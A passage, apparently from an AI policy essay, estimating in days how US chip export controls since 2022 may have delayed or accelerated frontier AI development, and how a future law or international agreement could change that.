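- **More room for caution.** Suppose there is a one in four chance that Anthropic's six-week delay depended on the lead that the controls preserved. If the frontier slips by only a third as much as Anthropic does, because its competitors carry on, the expected delay is three to four days.
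- **More political support for speed.** Suppose that tension over the controls helped American laboratories obtain 1% more compute, through faster construction for example. The frontier would then arrive two to four days earlier.

Together, these assumptions imply a delay of roughly three to ten days by early 2027. Each could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the 2% is probably too high, because each laboratory already has many American rivals. A reasonable range for the effect of the controls since 2022 is from a few days' acceleration to about ten days' delay.

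Over five years the effect could be much larger, because legislation or an international agreement could slow every leading laboratory at once. If such a measure delayed the frontier by the extra year or two that Amodei wants, each percentage point that the controls add to its chances would add four to seven days of expected delay, and five points would add 18 to 37 days. If the controls instead make such a measure less likely, by worsening relations with China, each point lost would bring the frontier forward by the same amount.
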